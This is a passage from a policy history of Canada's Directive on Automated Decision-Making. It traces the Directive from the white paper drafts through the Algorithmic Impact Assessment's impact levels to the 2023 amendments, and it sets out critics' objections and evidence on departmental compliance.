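*Bots at the Gate* dealt with immigration applicants, who were missing from the Secretariat's lists. The drafters had heard from the immigration department, which decides on applications and had attended the January, February and June meetings. The timeline shows no meeting with applicants and no official reply to the report. The Secretariat had officially been drafting the Directive for eleven months when the report came out, so the report cannot have prompted the decision to draft it. It could still have affected the drafts of the last five months.

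### Tracing a comment into the text

Showing that an outsider changed the white paper would require the person's comment, its date, and the wording before and after it. The log contains only dates and a few headings. Google documents normally keep an edit history that people with editing rights can open, so officials may have been able to see much more than is in the public record.

The December draft shows how little can be inferred without that history. On or about 7 December, the officials sent it to "FNIGC". The log does not spell out the initials, but they almost certainly stand for the First Nations Information Governance Centre, an organisation concerned with First Nations' control over data about their own communities. Version 2.0, four months later, did not discuss that control. Its only reference to Indigenous people is a remark that an Indigenous employee, like a veteran or someone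 born abroad, might work in ways that software measures badly. The Centre may not have replied, or it may have asked for changes that the officials declined or postponed.

The evidence that the Privacy Commissioner influenced the text is slightly stronger. Version 2.0 came six weeks after the officials sent the Commissioner a draft. It contains two copies of a passage on privacy assessments, only one of which names the *Privacy Act*, so someone apparently revised the passage and forgot to delete the old copy. The Commissioner's office may have suggested the revision, but a government lawyer could just as easily have made it.

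The log gives a reason only for removing the risk test, which is that the test belonged in a directive. That sounds like an official's decision about which kind of document should contain the rule, although an outside contributor could have proposed the change.

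## How the groundwork became the Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The clearest documentary link between the white paper and the Directive is a risk test. The drafters cut it in November 2017 because they thought it belonged in a directive, but they kept the idea. In version 2.0, five months later, the Government of Canada promised "a tool by which institutions can assess the degree of automation" that suited a programme, and said that guidance on governance could depend on the resulting risk score.

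The Algorithmic Impact Assessment became that tool. It scores a department's planned system, and the score determines which safeguards apply, whereas the promised tool would have advised the department on how far to automate.

Université Laval dates the move from white paper to impact assessment to March 2018. Version 2.0, a month later, still described the tool as forthcoming, though the team may have had a prototype by then. Version 2.0 does not reproduce the removed test, so it is unclear how many of the test's questions carried over.

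### Starting with decisions about people

Karlin told Accenture Federal Services that the team started small, with "a really definable problem": government making decisions about people. The team left out national security because it wanted to see whether the rules worked for mostly social services. He thought it was better to try something and find a couple of years later that parts of it failed than to do nothing.

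He also thought that most government services depend on a handful of factors, so a decision tree (a fixed series of questions) could often replace a black box. He admitted that this was a huge generalisation. If it is right, most departments could easily meet a duty to explain decisions, because most of their systems can be simple.

The team tested the rules on hypothetical systems, tracing how each rule would change a system's development. Such an exercise can show whether a requirement is confusing or needlessly burdensome, but not whether busy officials will comply with it or whether a refused applicant will understand the explanation. Karlin did not say how many systems the team tried or what it changed as a result.

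The exclusion for national security systems seems to have been a late addition. The draft of June 2018 exempted secret source code from publication but had no general exclusion. The Directive as published in 2021 excludes national security systems.

### The questionnaire and its scores

Corriveau described the assessment in a 2018 proposal for a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It was an electronic survey meant to replace earlier, long written assessments. Its questions covered what the system did, what kind of decision resulted, how much discretion the decision involved, and whether there was an audit trail and a way to complain.

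Each answer added or removed risk in five areas:

- the effect on individuals, businesses and communities
- the effect on government operations
- the complexity of the system
- data management
- procedural fairness, the legal duty to give people notice, a hearing and often reasons

The result was an impact level from 1 to 4. A department could see which answers had raised its score and how to lower it. The results would be public so that researchers and civil society could compare what departments were automating.

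Departments score their own systems, and the Directive requires outside experts to review a system only from Level II upwards. If a department underestimates a system's effects and scores it at Level I, no reviewer has to check the answers. The main safeguard is publication of the results, which works only if someone outside the department reads them and knows enough about the programme to question them.

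Corriveau called scoring the team's greatest challenge. The team had developed two methods, but he considered neither optimal and did not describe them. One likely difficulty is that the five areas differ so much. If good data management lowers the same total that a severe effect on someone's rights raises, a well-run system can appear less serious than it is. Corriveau hoped people at the conference would run real cases through the questionnaire to check whether it produced the expected levels.

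An early working version survives as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. It had around 57 questions, took 35 minutes to complete and used the same five scoring areas. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, which cites a 2018 piece by Karlin and Corriveau, described Canada's approach as "checklist-style". Corriveau had worried about whether the team was asking the right questions, and the list has since grown. One later edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the Secretariat has since raised these to 65 and 41.

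To show why the tool was needed, he cited an Ipsos poll from May 2018. Only 22% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms in human resources decisions, 28% to use AI to implement policies such as those on who can immigrate, and 30% to use algorithms to decide who gets support such as employment insurance. He concluded that technology was diverging from what the public would accept. The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't show that an impact assessment would change anyone's mind. The Directive would also leave out human resources decisions, the least accepted of the three uses.

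### From a draft standard to a directive

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés* (2018), the French version of Draft 1.0, includes a log of changes from May and June 2018. On 4 May the drafters replaced an advisory board with peer review and added a requirement to release source code. On 6 June they began to scale the requirements by impact level. On 15 June they relaxed the duty to explain high-impact decisions by requiring disclosure of "variables" instead of "all the variables", because case law would guide many of those decisions.

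The drafters made the text a directive only on 25 June 2018. This fits a Canadian blogger's description of an early online draft as a "standard". So the drafters had a binding rule in mind from November 2017, but took another seven months to decide its final rank.

Draft 1.0 was stricter than the final directive in several respects. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an English checklist of the draft's requirements, lists the same approvals and duty to publish code. The table compares the draft with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which keeps the effective date of April 2019.

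| Subject | Draft 1.0, June 2018 | Text published in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems already in use | Assessment within three months, then full compliance "in a timely manner" | Not covered |
| Approval at Level II | Government-wide architecture review board | None |
| Approval at Level III | The same board | Deputy head |
| Source code | Publish all of it, unless classified or exempted by the board | Publish custom code that the government owns, with wider exceptions |
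| Public reporting on performance | Every year | No interval given |
| Human decision-maker | No requirement | Required at Levels III and IV |

The first change probably mattered most. Under the draft, departments would have had to examine the software they already used. The 2021 text covers only systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so an older system could stay in use indefinitely without an assessment. The law firm Osler advised suppliers to check whether their existing products fell within the Directive's scope, so the exemption may have been less clear at first.

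The expected results also changed. Draft 1.0 included greater use of automated systems. The later text instead lists responsible decisions, fewer negative effects and public information.

The rule on human decision-makers appeared between late June and the end of November. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Canada Treasury Board’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, by Jie Zhu, described a version that required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. No available record connects the change to that autumn's consultations or to the warnings in *Bots at the Gate*, though either could have prompted it.

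### A campsite and a quarantine order

Karlin explained the impact levels by contrasting a campsite booking with a quarantine order. If software handled both and both fell within the Directive's scope, the booking would presumably be Level I. The quarantine order is harder to place. Taking away someone's liberty suggests a very high impact, but a quarantine may last only two weeks, and the Directive says that Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual effects. The table therefore gives the requirements for both Level III and Level IV.

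| Requirement | Campsite, Level I | Quarantine, Level III | Quarantine, Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel, plus published details of how the system works, its role, any reviews and its training data | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results; a web page of frequent questions is enough | With the order itself | Same as Level III |
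| Peer review | None | One qualified reviewer, or specifications published in a peer-reviewed journal | Two qualified reviewers, or the same kind of publication |
| Human involvement | None needed | People can intervene during the process, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

These requirements come from the 2021 text, which appears close to the original. The Ontario Bar Association's *Strengthening Government’s Directive on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2019) quotes the same definition of an automated decision system. The notice rule may have changed, because Zhu's account of the late 2018 draft mentions only a notice on a website.

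Even the campsite system needs a published assessment, tests for biased data, continued monitoring and information about how to challenge a refusal. But protection increases most between Levels II and III, where a human decision-maker becomes compulsory. A department that places a system at Level II can let software refuse people without an official seeing their cases.

The legal scholar Paul Daly criticised this feature in Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making*. He argued that Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an algorithm to pursue welfare debts and became a national scandal, might not have counted as high-impact under the Canadian rules because its consequences were reversible. The objection is strong, because someone may miss the rent before the government repays money it wrongly collected. The definitions also cover health and economic interests, so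 a careful assessor could still have chosen a higher level, but that would have depended on the judgement of the department running the scheme.

### What survived from the white paper

| White paper proposal | Outcome in the Directive |
|---|---|
| Match controls to risk | Adopted, through four impact levels |
| Test a system before using it | Adopted at every level, mainly as tests for bias |
| Tell applicants beforehand that an algorithm will process their case | Weakened: no notice at Level I |
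| Let an informed person reconsider a refusal | Weakened: departments must offer whatever recourse already applies |
| Keep ownership of algorithms | Weakened: proprietary software allowed, with rights to test and audit it |
| Keep training data while a system is in use | Dropped as an explicit rule |
| Make officers record why they rejected a recommendation | Dropped as an explicit rule |
| Ban unsupervised AI decisions about staff | Dropped |
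| Create an oversight body | Replaced by peer review |
| Use diverse development teams | Dropped |
| Study whether people should be able to opt out | No opt-out |

The Directive covers fixed-rule software as well as machine learning, in line with the white paper's reasoning.

The Directive applied only to external services, so it dropped the earlier ban on unsupervised decisions about staff. Starting with services to the public was a reasonable way to limit a first rule, but it left public servants without a protection that the drafters had considered necessary a year earlier.

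Removing the advisory board also had a drawback, because a permanent body could have received complaints and noticed the same fault in several departments. A peer reviewer examines one system, and the department chooses the reviewer, who may be a paid contractor. The 2021 text lists "a data and automation advisory board" among the possible reviewers, so part of the idea returned, but only as an option. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to peer review of automated decision systems* (2025) came out almost six years after the launch. Until then, departments had a list of eligible reviewers but no official guide devoted to what a review should involve.

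The white paper's call for diverse teams has no equivalent in the Directive either. Since 2023 the Directive has required a Gender-based Analysis Plus at the higher levels, which examines how a project's effects vary with people's gender and other aspects of identity. The analysis concerns the system's effects, so a department can comply regardless of who is on its team.

The lack of an opt-out is less clearly a loss, since the white paper had only recommended further research on the idea. The Directive partly addresses the concern by having a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At the lower levels, an applicant who objects to automation has no right under the Directive to ask that a person decide from the outset.

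### The launch and the deadline

Canada's open government plan for 2018 to 2020, reproduced in the Open Government Partnership's *Digital Government and Services*, set a target of January 2019 for the Directive and July 2019 for the assessment tool. Zhu's article gave 26 November 2018 as the date of effect, so the drafters had at one point hoped to move faster. The Directive was launched on 4 March 2019, about five weeks after the end of January. The archived questionnaire refers to the "proposed" Directive, so a working version of the tool was online before the launch, ahead of its July target.

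The partnership's reviewers criticized such targets, noting that the plan counted completed activities but had no measure of whether they achieved anything. They also thought the AI work mainly spread information within the public service, and found it unclear how this served open government.

Departments then had a year from the effective date of 1 April 2019 to comply. Because older systems were exempt, this delay meant that software bought during the first year could escape the rules permanently.

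### How the early choices held up

Critics challenged the Directive's narrow scope almost at once. In April 2019, Michael Karanicolas called for a wider one in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later listed scope among the Directive's challenges and risks, along with explanations and peer review. The report was a consultation paper and did not represent the government's official view.

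The April 2023 amendments to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* removed both the limit to external services and the explicit exclusion of national security systems. The amended text still refers to decisions about "a client" without defining the word, so it is not obvious from the text alone that the directive protects employees. The amendments also required departments to publish peer reviews, or summaries of them, before using a system, and to test both the data and the underlying model for bias. Explanations of refusals had to cover the data, the criteria and the main factors behind the decision.

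Karlin had expected the team to learn from mistakes, and these changes suggest that it did, though more slowly than planned. Under the 2021 text, reviews were to take place every six months. At that rate there would have been seven by autumn 2022, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd review* (2022) shows officials still consulting on the third. The amended Directive changed the interval to two years. The Secretariat then planned to publish the results of a fourth review in late spring 2025.

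Evidence about compliance is mixed. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) reported early signs of trouble ten months after the deadline. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police had used the assessment by August 2024. The Open Government Portal includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the vaccination check in ArriveCAN, the pandemic border app. Published assessments show that some departments followed the rules, but not how many systems lacked a required assessment.

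Daly's most serious criticism was that the Directive is soft law, meaning official guidance that courts do not treat as binding, and that it provides no sanctions. Citing Teresa Scassa's *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021), he also argued that it does too little about officials who defer to a machine's recommendation. The white paper had warned about such deference, but the Directive did not include the paper's proposed remedies.

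Daly overstated his case on sanctions. The Directive's section on consequences allows the Treasury Board to take any measure permitted by the *Financial Administration Act* and refers to penalties for institutions and individuals. The government also describes the assessment as mandatory, which it is within the public service. But the Treasury Board decides whether to act, and the Directive gives applicants refused by the software no role in that decision. They can use whatever appeal their programme already offers, and the Directive gives them no separate way to complain if a department skipped the assessment.
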